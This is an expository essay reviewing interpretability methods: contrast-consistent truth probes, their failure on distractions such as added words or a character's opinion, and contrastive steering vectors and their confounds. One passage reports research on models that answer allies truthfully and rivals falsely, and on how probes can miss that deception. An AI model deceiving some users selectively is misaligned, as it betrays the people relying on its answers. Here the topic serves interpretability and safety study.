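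Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their data sets, so their results could not reveal the problem. Balancing also requires labels, which the method is meant to do without. Researchers trying to replicate the work later unbalanced the data by discarding some of the questions with one of the two answers. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy fell as the imbalance grew, and so did the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. Moving the threshold between positive and negative doesn't change how a probe ranks examples, so the probes must also have found worse directions. The decline was milder on a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, and CCS still performed surprisingly well on some data sets.

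In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with solutions to school maths problems, varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. The derivation implies that CCS and PCA should do worse at both extremes, where 4p(1 − p) is zero. They did significantly worse when every solution was correct, but when every solution was wrong, they did as well as with balanced data or better.

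The derivation assumes that truth has the same effect t in every pair. If some wrong solutions are blatantly wrong and others only slightly, the effect varies in size, and centring removes only its average. The remaining variation would still lie along t. The effect may vary less among correct solutions, which would explain the asymmetry, but Canavan and colleagues did not test this.

They also tried a naturally unbalanced task, spotting malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two things is larger, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion version.

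### Banana, shed and Alice

Even with balanced answers, the losses do not distinguish truth from other properties. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes/no property of the question can bring both losses to zero. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set P⁺ = h(q) and P⁻ = 1 − h(q). The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both losses are zero. The prediction for the question is then h(q), whether the property is that the right answer is yes or that the question has an even number of letters.

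A second theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be converted into one with exactly the same loss that predicts whatever property we choose. (It uses a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.) The theorems concern functions in general, but a linear probe can express only some functions, so we need experiments to determine which one CCS finds in practice.

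To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The task was still to tell whether the review was positive. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word and classified sentiment no better than chance. CCS's results depended on its random starting point, and a substantial number of runs predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations contained the sentiment, but it was not their most prominent feature.

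The "Banana" experiment was artificial, so the next one used a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice avoided calling anything a company because she disliked capitalism, and earlier examples in the prompt showed her doing so. Almost half of the CCS runs then predicted Alice's answer about companies, while PCA and clustering stayed accurate.

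The effect varied by task and model. On a topic-classification task with the Banana and Shed endings, PCA and clustering still found the topic in Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had additional training to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words, and the probes tracked Alice's view only after it was repeated several times. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of three models.

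Canavan and colleagues found similar failures with a more natural distraction. They used politicians' statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning, and asked in the prompt whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method still gave answers that matched the political leaning better than the facts. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which builds on CCS, interprets the output of such a probe as the model's internal estimate of truth. These experiments give reason to doubt that interpretation unless someone has ruled out that the probe is tracking something else.

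### How a shared word survives the subtraction

The Banana result is puzzling because both texts in a pair end in the same added word. In the additive picture, the word adds the same vector to both, so it should cancel in the difference. A probe that responded only to "Banana" would also violate consistency, because it would raise P⁺ and P⁻ together.

Information about the word can remain after subtraction only if the activations contain an interaction between the word and the answer. Here w is +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, and s is +1 for a text that gives the answer "positive" and −1 for one that gives "negative".

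| End of the text | w | s | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Subtracting each "negative" row from the "positive" row above it leaves 0 for a direction for w. A direction for s leaves +2 in every pair, which the centring removes. A direction for w × s leaves +2 for Banana and −2 for Shed, so neither subtraction weakens it. The algebra is the same as for truth, and splitting the reviews evenly between the two words maximises the distraction's variance.

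The product w × s carries the same information as an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. It is the interaction that the crossed design of bar heights and axes was built to measure. Truth has this form too, as a commenter pointed out in reply to Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). A text that calls a review positive or negative is true when that label matches the right answer, so truth is the product of the right answer and s. If a method keeps one such product, there is no obvious reason why it would discard another.

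Marks at first found it very hard to believe that models contain XORs like the one for Banana. Truth helps a model predict text, but it is hard to see how "exactly one of 'positive' and 'Banana' is present" would. If a model has one direction for each of two features, a linear probe on those directions can't read their XOR, so the model has to compute the XOR and give it a separate direction. The number of possible XORs also grows exponentially with the number of features.

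Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that the extra direction could be useful by default. With directions for two features and their XOR, later layers can compute any logical function of the two features with a linear operation. This might be especially useful for a statement followed by "Yes" or "No". Shah said the team's unpublished plots of the activations supported the claim, but he did not expect it to hold everywhere. Marks ran experiments intended to refute the claim and concluded that Shah was right.

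Models may represent XORs because they are useful, or only as a by-product of other computations. A comment under Marks's post describes how such a by-product could arise. A neuron that helps to represent one feature may be closer to saturation when another feature is present, so the first feature is represented slightly differently depending on the second. Any such dependence is an interaction, and a probe can detect it even if the model doesn't use it.

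Shah expected these odd XORs to be usually faint. He thought that without centring, CCS would mostly have found the direction for s, the answer at the end of the text. Centring removes that strong direction and leaves weaker ones for CCS to find. It did not create the Banana signal, but it probably helped make it the most prominent signal left.

The Alice experiments require a less unusual interaction. If Alice has called the review positive, the product of her opinion and the label indicates whether the label repeats her word. Tracking repeated words is useful for predicting text, so a language model is likely to do it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may detect only this match, not Alice's beliefs.

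### Centring each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions with a more specific baseline. Their method, Cluster-Norm, has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. This cancels whatever has opposite signs on the two sides and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana".
2. Group the averages into clusters of similar pairs.
3. Centre and rescale the "Yes" side and the "No" side separately within each cluster.

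In a cluster where every text ends in "Banana", w is constant, so w × s is a constant multiple of s and centring removes both. Centring does not remove truth as long as the cluster contains questions with different answers.

The results for Mistral-7B, with accuracy measured against the real sentiment of the reviews, were:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster-Norm | Probe with labels |
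|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Added random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

This is a large improvement in three of the four rows. Farquhar and colleagues had also found that accuracy changes with the wording of the prompt, and Cluster-Norm made no difference to this problem. On a set of tricky factual claims, PCA scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with one that asked for careful, literal answers, whichever kind of centring Laurito and colleagues used.

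The repair also has the balance problem, now within each cluster. Laurito and colleagues note that the pair average must contain no information about the answer. This may well not hold for film reviews, because the review appears in both halves of the pair and its sentiment remains in the average. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every question in a cluster would have the same answer, and centring would remove the signal that distinguishes true answers from false ones. Small clusters carry a similar risk. The method allows clusters of five, and five questions drawn at random from a balanced set have a one in sixteen chance of all having the same answer.

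Canavan and colleagues tested Cluster-Norm on maths problems in which the prompt added that a professor favoured one of two solutions. Most methods scored more than 10 percentage points lower with this addition, and Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. One possible reason is that the professor names a different number in each problem, so the pairs lack a common word to cluster on, such as Alice's "positive" or "negative".

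### Looking for opposition instead of variance

To repair the method, Schouten and Bloem change the search but keep the ordinary centring. PCA on differences looks for the direction with the largest Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b). The two variances can dominate this sum even if they have nothing to do with the answers "Yes" and "No". Schouten and Bloem subtract them, which leaves −2 Cov(a, b). This measures how strongly the two sides of a contrast pair move in opposite directions.

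For example, the two sides might be uncorrelated along one direction, with variance 100 each, and exact opposites along another, with variance 9 each. PCA scores these directions 200 and 36, so it picks the first. The new measure scores them 0 and 18, so it picks the second. Finding the best direction is an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starting point.

The difference matters most when the reading comes from the full stop after the answer. These are accuracies in per cent for Llama 2 7B:

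| Data set | CCS, median (range over 30 runs) | PCA | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 |
| Cities and countries | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank (inference) | 93 (48–94) | 86 | 89 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 |

In the first three rows, PCA found a direction that predicted truth with 92–97% accuracy, but it was the second or fourth principal component rather than the first. So although PCA matches CCS on average in Burns and colleagues' results, it can fail badly where truth isn't the direction of greatest variance.

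The eigenvalues also help to diagnose a data set. If one is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. In COPA, whose questions ask for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stood out at the answer token. The first direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, because the two choices often differ in that way too. The second predicted the right choice with 70% accuracy. A user without labels would see two candidates but would have to inspect examples to tell which was truth. The method would not remove the Banana signal either, since that signal is perfectly opposed within each pair.

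Schouten and Bloem also ran a crossed version with statements about cities, varying whether the country was correct and whether the sentence contained a negation. The first three directions separated true statements from false ones, correct countries from incorrect ones, and negated sentences from plain ones. Truth here is the XOR of the other two properties, so the model had a direction for each property and one for their combination, as Shah had suggested. But a model needs this combination, so the result is little evidence about whether models also represent useless ones.

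A probe trained with labels can still find the wrong feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines models that answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. In conversations with an ally, the true answer is always the one the model gives, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot distinguish truth from the model's answer. On conversations with a rival, this probe's AUROC was 0.006, meaning it reversed true and false almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

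## Steering vectors averaged over answer pairs

Researchers building a steering vector usually know which answer shows the behaviour they want, whereas CCS has to find truth without knowing which answers are true. They can therefore average the differences between the two answers' activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) named this method contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It uses multiple-choice questions with two options, such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researcher runs each question through the model twice, ending once with the letter of the impatient option and once with the letter of the patient one, and subtracts the patient activation at the letter from the impatient one. The average over several hundred questions is a steering vector for short-sightedness. To steer a reply, the researcher adds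 a multiple of this vector to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt.

The activation at a single letter can contain the behaviour because the model has already read what the letter stands for. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat continue after one of the letters, it typically justified that answer. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Adding it raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector, however, lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

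### Balancing the letters

The two runs share a question but end in different letters, and the letter has a strong effect on the activation. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter, whereas separation by behaviour emerged only about a third of the way through the layers. Ignoring noise, the difference for question i is

d_i = t + z_i·u.

Here t is the effect of choosing the behaviour instead of its opposite, and u is the effect of ending in "A" instead of "B". The number z_i is +1 if the behaviour is option A and −1 if it is option B. If the behaviour is option A in a share q of the questions, the average difference is

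t + (2q − 1)·u.

If the behaviour were always option A, the vector would be t + u. Adding it would push the model towards "A" whatever that option said, and a test that also always put the behaviour at A would count this as successful steering. When q is one half, the letter's contribution cancels out. For this reason, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter stood for the behaviour in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. If the letter is chosen by coin toss for each of 250 questions, the remaining contribution is typically 1/√250, or about 6%, of u, which could matter if u is much larger than t. Making the behaviour option A in exactly half the questions removes this remainder.

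The labels reverse the roles that wording and meaning had in CCS:

| Method | Subtraction | Same in every pair | Changes sign between pairs | What the method uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | "Yes" minus "No" | Wording | Truth | Variation around the average |
| Contrastive activation addition | Behaviour minus its opposite | Behaviour | Letter | The average |

### Inputs that move the wrong way

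Tan and colleagues tested the method on 40 data sets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the logit of the letter that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. They measured this difference with the vector multiplied by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line, and called its slope *steerability*. Steerability varied widely between questions in the same data set. In several data sets it was negative for almost half the questions, so adding the vector made the desired answer to those questions less likely. A vector with no systematic effect would also move about half the questions the wrong way.

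Some of this variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had balanced A against B, or "Yes" against "No", but many vectors still worked much better when the matching answer had one particular label. The favoured letter was B in a corrigibility data set and A in a data set about a model's awareness of being a language model.

A balanced vector can behave like this if adding it moves the logits by r towards whichever letter matches the behaviour, and also by a fixed amount b towards A. The matching answer then gains r + b when it is A and r − b when it is B. With r = 1 and b = 2, the gains are 3 and −1. The average gain of 1 looks like success, but half the questions move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues did find two separate clusters of questions in several of the data sets that were hard to steer.

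Balancing the training pairs can't rule out such a b, because later layers may favour one letter in response to the vector even if the vector contains no information about the letter. Balancing the test questions only hides b in the average, so researchers have to report results for each letter separately to see it.

The labels left much of the variation unexplained in many data sets. Steerability in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.77 across data sets, even though the models differ in size and training. This suggests that some behaviours are hard to steer mainly because of the data, or because of something both models do with it.

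### What predicts a working vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the activations that produce the vector. This master's thesis uses 36 of the multiple-choice data sets and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 others to test it. Braun took two measurements before any steering:

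- *Agreement* is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference.
- *Separability* is the gap between the two classes along the line through their means, divided by their typical standard deviation along that line.

Both had statistically significant rank correlations with all three measures of success: the data set's steerability rank, the average effect and the share of questions that moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50%.

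Braun also compared the lengths of the individual differences with the length of their average, which shrinks when they point in different directions. The individual differences were about twice as long as the average in the most steerable data sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a data set have the same length, the mean cosine between each difference and the average is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 in the best data sets and below 0.25 in the worst. Even a successful steering vector is therefore typically about 60 degrees away from the differences it summarises. Where the letters are balanced, they cause some of this spread, because u cancels in the average but remains in each difference.

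Where a steering vector represents its answer pairs badly, averaging over more pairs would not help. In most data sets, the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500, so the average was already precise.

Higher agreement doesn't always bring better steering, either. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some of which added an instruction or worked examples before the question to encourage the behaviour on one side of each pair and discourage it on the other. These additions raised agreement, and in two of the formats ten pairs were enough to nearly determine the vector. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others. Vectors from different formats for the same behaviour had cosines as low as 0.07, a result also reported in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). An instruction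 that appears in every pair adds the same difference each time, which raises agreement even if that difference has little to do with the behaviour. Agreement is more useful for comparing data sets that share a prompt format.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the test to six newer models, 38 data sets and many layers. Besides agreement, they used a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes.

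| Correlation with steerability (Pearson) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Range over the six models | 0.69–0.82 | 0.63–0.82 |
| All models, after removing differences between data sets | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| All models, after removing differences between layers | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The length of the vector may account for part of these strong correlations. Steerability is the change in the logits per unit of multiplier, and one unit adds the whole vector, so a longer vector gives a bigger push. The vector's squared length is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on their personality data sets, and the full ratio generally predicted better than either part alone, except in one model. Length also poorly explains Braun's result on wrong-way questions, because a weaker push should not usually reverse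 the effect.

Bhattarai and Alhanai then built artificial activations from thousands of random directions, one of which was the target. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the target direction. But in this simulation, only the target differed systematically between the two classes. In real data, an unrelated difference, such as an exclamation mark at the end of every positive example, would also raise the ratio.

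### Mean, principal component or classifier

If the mean represents its pairs so loosely, another direction might do better. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that it won't, at least by one standard. They look for the vector v that brings each non-matching activation as close as possible to its matching partner, measured by the average squared distance. If d is the difference for a random pair and m is the mean difference, then

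E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖².

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m. The mean therefore minimises the average squared distance for any distribution of pairs where these averages are finite.

The theorem assumes that the goal is to get close to the matching activation and that errors in all directions matter equally. A model's answer may depend on a few directions much more than on the rest, so the closest vector may not be the one that changes behaviour most. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the best constant shift is good for any particular input.

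Principal component analysis removes the average and looks only at the remainder. If every difference were the same, there would be no remainder and no principal component. With balanced letters and no noise, the remainder for each question is z_i·u, so the first component is exactly the letter direction. The procedure that can find truth in yes/no pairs would here find the difference between "A" and "B". (Without centring, and with t and u at right angles, it would find whichever of the two is longer.)

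Training a classifier finds the direction that best separates the classes, which may leave out much of the difference between them. Suppose the behaviour shifts two coordinates by 1 each, and the coordinates have independent noise with variance 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Linear discriminant analysis weights the second coordinate 100 times as heavily as the first. Adding a vector in that direction would hardly move the first coordinate, while adding the mean difference would move both equally.

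Braun found that linear discriminant analysis fully separated the classes even in data sets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model distinguishes them cleanly, because Braun fitted the direction and measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of that size, even if the labels are random.

Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Averaged over the seven, the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour was, in per cent:

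| Vector | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the differences | 71 | 23 |
| First principal component of the differences | 53 | 42 |
| First principal component of the activations | 53 | 45 |
| Classifier direction | 56 | 33 |

The mean difference clearly performs better than the principal components, but the comparison mixes direction with length. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length 1 and tried multipliers up to 3, while the mean difference kept its own length. The components may have failed because they pointed towards the letter or because the added vectors were too short. A comparison at equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

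### Reading a difference with the wrong dictionary

Knowing that a vector works does not tell a researcher what it contains. A natural next step is to give it to a sparse autoencoder, whose learned directions are called features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a corrigibility vector from 340 pairs, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and a publicly available autoencoder. They also gave the autoencoder a vector of zeros. Four features were among the top five for both:

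| Feature | Strength for the steering vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The reading is therefore almost entirely a subtraction artifact. An autoencoder computes the strengths of its features as

f(a) = σ(W·a + b),

where W is a matrix, b is a constant called the bias, and σ sets negative values to zero. Ordinary activations contain a large part that is present whatever the text, and it points strongly against feature 4888. During training, the autoencoder learned a bias of about 86 for this feature, which offsets the constant part and keeps the feature near zero on normal text. The steering vector lacks the constant part, because subtraction removed it. The bias then has nothing to offset, and the feature appears to be strongly active.

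Scaling the vector to the length of an ordinary activation can't restore a component that has cancelled, because scaling only multiplies what is left in the vector.

Mayne and colleagues also found a problem with signs. A steering vector should have a negative amount of any feature that is stronger on the non-matching side, but σ doesn't allow negative strengths. This affected 51.2% of the features that were active on either side. Feature 14004, for example, was strong on non-corrigible answers and absent from corrigible ones, yet the autoencoder gave it a strength of zero in the steering vector. It instead gave a positive strength to feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of answer. The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.82, so subtracting 14004 changes the vector in much the same way as adding 3517.

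The logit lens avoids these problems, because in Tuomi's version it gives the same scores whether the subtraction comes before or after it. An autoencoder has a bias and a cut-off, which make the order matter. Mayne and colleagues accordingly suggest decomposing each activation first and subtracting the feature strengths afterwards:

f(h_A) − f(h_B) instead of f(h_A − h_B).

This gives the autoencoder only the kind of input it was trained on, and the result can be negative. It also introduces the autoencoder's errors twice, once for each side. Mayne and colleagues proposed this remedy but did not test it.

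### A dictionary trained on differences

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train a new autoencoder on the differences themselves. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, has four steps:

1. Record the activation at every token of the replies in a positive and a negative data set. Pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch.
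2. Subtract within each pair, and train a small autoencoder on the resulting differences.
3. Steer the model with each learned direction, and have another language model describe how the replies change.
4. Keep the directions that are relevant to the positive data set, have the described effect on new prompts and don't duplicate one another.

The training data no longer contain the large constant part, so the encoder doesn't need to learn a bias to offset it. The decoder, which turns feature strengths back into a vector, has no bias, and Hiramatsu and colleagues do not centre the data. Each reconstructed difference is therefore only a sum of learned directions. The strengths still can't be negative, but the autoencoder can learn a separate direction for "less of this feature" if such decreases are common among the differences.

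One experiment used the mean difference between unsafe replies (the positive data set) and safe replies (the negative one) as a steering vector. The vector included components related to refusing requests. Removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way, which is better evidence of what they do than a plausible label alone. An "unsafe" vector can therefore contain something quite different from what its name suggests.

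When each positive activation is paired with its most similar negative, several positives can share the same partner, so some negatives count many times and others not at all. The average of the paired differences is then no longer the ordinary difference-in-means, and the autoencoder is trained on a somewhat different contrast from the one it is meant to explain. The pairing is intended to cancel the current token and leave the difference in context, but it may also cancel signal if the closest negative activation already contains some of the behaviour.

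The final filter can also discard changes of style or tone that were part of the original vector, and these are often side effects a user would want to know about. The remaining directions are easier to use for steering, but they don't include everything the subtraction left in.

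## A steering vector that appeared to repair logical reasoning

Randomising the answer letters removes them from a steering vector only if the letter can vary while the behaviour stays the same. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a vector for which such variation was nearly impossible. They wanted the model to answer correctly, but the right answer was the same word on every question the model failed.

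### A model that always answers "entailment"

Yuan and Vlachos gave models a statement and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed from the statement ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and tested it on 16,384 items:

| Statement | Conclusion | Right answer | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
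| Alice is a friend of Bob | Bob is a friend of Alice | Entailment | 9,374 | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob, and Bob than Charlie | Alice is taller than Charlie | Entailment | 2,053 | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob | Alice is married to Alice | Contradiction | 2,869 | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob, and Bob is next to Charlie | Alice is next to Charlie | Contradiction | 2,088 | 0% |

The model classified none of the 4,957 contradictions correctly. Its overall accuracy was still 70%, because 70% of the items were entailments. Changing the answer words to "Yes" and "No", or to "A" and "B", did not help.

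The last rule is dubious because its conclusion can be true even though it doesn't follow. For example, France borders Belgium, Belgium borders Germany, and France also borders Germany. The benchmark has no "undetermined" answer, so it counts such items as contradictions. The marriage items don't have this problem, and the model failed all of those as well.

In a survey of 18 models on 65,536 items, twelve identified fewer than 1% of the contradictions. Five of these twelve also got more than 90% of the entailments wrong, so their errors were not specific to contradictions.

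### The cure and the confound

Yuan and Vlachos built the vector from activations at layer 13 of 16. They averaged the activations for 100 contradictions that the model got right with worked examples in its prompt, then subtracted the average for 100 that it got wrong without worked examples. They scaled the result to a length of 1.5 and added it at every token the model generated.

Applying the vector only to the contradiction rules raised accuracy on those rules to 100%. Accuracy on the other rules did not change, because the vector was not applied to them. The published figures for this selective steering come from a separate run of about 146,000 predictions, in which the unsteered model was already right 15% of the time. Three other models also reached 100%, one of them on only 256 items.

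Choosing which rules get the vector reveals the correct answer, since every item under the chosen rules is a contradiction. Any intervention that made the model write "contradiction" would have scored 100% on those items. Yuan and Vlachos present this setup as a best case for the vector, not as a deployable method.

The subtraction makes such a result likely. In the additive picture, the difference between a success and a failure is

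v = c + u + g.

Here c is the effect of reasoning correctly, u is the effect of being about to write "contradiction" instead of "entailment", and g is the effect of having worked examples in the prompt. Both sides consist of contradictions, so the effect of problem type cancels. But every success ends in "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so u remains in full, just as the effect of the answer letter would if the behaviour were always option A. Because of this *label-outcome confound*, the vector could correct the failure even if c were zero.

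### Applying the vector to rules the model already handles

If the vector repaired the model's reasoning, it should do no harm where the model already gets the answer right. Yuan and Vlachos turn this into a test called *cross-rule transfer*:

1. Find rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Apply the vector to every test item under those rules.
3. Measure the new accuracy and count how many errors consist of the word the vector was meant to encourage.
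4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the vector as a repair. If it falls and the errors are mostly that word, classify it as an override of the answer.

Yuan and Vlachos drew 500 items from the two entailment rules. Steering reduced Llama's accuracy on them from 99.6% (498 correct) to 40.4% (202 correct), and the steered model labelled the other 298 as contradictions. Five fresh samples of 500 gave nearly the same result. They also built a vector from failures on MNLI, a standard collection of more natural sentence pairs. That vector reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4% on a subset whose size they do not give.

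This is good evidence against a general repair. I'm less convinced that the vector destroyed a competence, as Yuan and Vlachos describe it. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on rules where that is always the correct answer, without any reasoning, so the 95% condition doesn't separate it from a competent model. A better test would use a model that already handles some rules of each kind.

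The vector also corrected the answer on every contradiction item but made it wrong on only about 60% of the entailment items. The model must therefore have processed the two kinds of item somewhat differently, perhaps only because "Alice is married to Alice" is an odd sentence. Weaker steering might have taken advantage of that difference.

Yuan and Vlachos tried weaker vectors, but their results conflict. They write that no strength restored accuracy on contradictions without ruining it on entailments, yet their table lists 100% accuracy for strengths from 0.25 to 1. That would be a complete success if the figure covered both kinds of item. If it covers only contradictions, the effect on entailments is unknown. The entry for strength 1.5 is also puzzling, because with all contradictions and 40.4% of entailments right, overall accuracy should be about 58%, but the table lists 68%.

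Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct shows why the test needs an entry condition. It got only 45.2% of its 500 entailments right before steering. Its vector pushed it towards "entailment", which reduced the false contradictions from 270 to 129 and raised accuracy to 74.2%. Because "entailment" is the right answer to all 500, any push towards that word will raise accuracy, even without a repair that carries over to new rules. Yuan and Vlachos therefore offer Qwen only as a comparison. It is hard to see how a vector that favours "entailment" could also have brought Qwen to 100% on the contradiction rules, as they report. A Gemma model met the entry condition with 98.9%, but they give no transfer result for it, so the main test covers only one model, with about a billion parameters.

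### Comparing the vector with a bias on one word

Someone who only wants a model to write "contradiction" more often can add a constant to that word's logit. Yuan and Vlachos did this with a constant of 3, chosen to match the vector's effect on the logits. Like the vector, this bias gave 100% on the contradiction rules when they applied it only there. They then used both interventions on three other reasoning tests, with 100 questions each:

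| Llama's accuracy (%) | Unsteered | Steering vector | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SpartQA (positions of blocks) | 71 | 29 | 29 |
| ProntoQA (chains of deduction) | 54 | 46 | 46 |

The accuracies before and after steering add up to 100 in each row because the model answered "entailment" to every question before steering and "contradiction" to every question afterwards. Any steering strong enough to cause this switch would give the same numbers, so the perfect match is weaker evidence of equivalence than it looks.

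A more informative experiment varied when the vector was applied. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and then give its label. Applying the vector only at the label produced 100% recovery, while applying it only during the reasoning produced none. The vector therefore changed the final answer without changing the written reasoning.

Researchers can also check the weights directly. Adding αv at the last layer changes the logits by αvW, where W is the output matrix. If v points along the difference between W's vectors for "contradiction" and "entailment", steering is the same as a logit bias on the two words. At layer 13 this equivalence is only approximate, because later layers transform the vector. Yuan and Vlachos recommend reporting the cosine between v and that difference vector, but they do not report it for their own v.

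Their other controls vary in strength. Replacing the mean difference with a first principal component caused a similar collapse on the entailment rules, to 44.2%. They also transferred Llama's vector to Qwen through a linear map fitted to 1,000 pairs of activations, which raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. This suggests the models share a direction, but the direction could represent contradictions themselves as well as the word.

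In the shuffle control, Yuan and Vlachos assigned the labels "success" and "failure" at random, and the resulting vector still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". They explain that the successes were almost all entailments and the failures almost all contradictions, but this conflicts with their description of a vector built from contradictions alone. Chance could also explain the result. If 200 activations are split at random into two groups of 100, the groups typically differ by about 7 percentage points in their share of "contradiction" answers, and scaling the vector to a fixed length magnifies this small difference. If the difference between the two answers dominates the activations, shuffled vectors will tend to align with it, but they will point towards "entailment" as often as towards "contradiction".

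The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B don't fit the explanation that the vector simply forces one label. Accuracy on CLUTRR rose from 0 to 100%, and the steered model used both labels. Half the answers in this test are entailments, so forcing one label would give only 50%. Yuan and Vlachos attribute the rise to formatting, because the unsteered model had rarely produced an answer in the required form. The vector may therefore have let the model express answers it could already work out.

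Yuan and Vlachos propose three remedies but test none of them:

- Balance the successes and failures within each class, so that the label cancels.
- Remove the part of the vector that lies along the labels' output directions.
- Swap the label words in the prompts, so that the same logic leads to different words.

The first works in principle because a success on an entailment ends in "entailment" and a failure ends in "contradiction", so the label's effect is −u, which cancels the +u from the contradictions. But Llama got only about 31 of the 11,427 entailments wrong, so there are few failures to average.

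### When a push towards one word helps

Steering a model towards one word can improve its reasoning if that word opens the reply. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, told models to answer maths questions directly, then subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The right answers more often began with "To", as in "To find the total". Dutta and colleagues steered the eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose shift between the two averages most favoured such openings. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 66.8% to 83.7%, and its average reply grew from 93 to 143 tokens. A reply that opens with "To" usually continues with a derivation, whereas "contradiction" comes after the reasoning.

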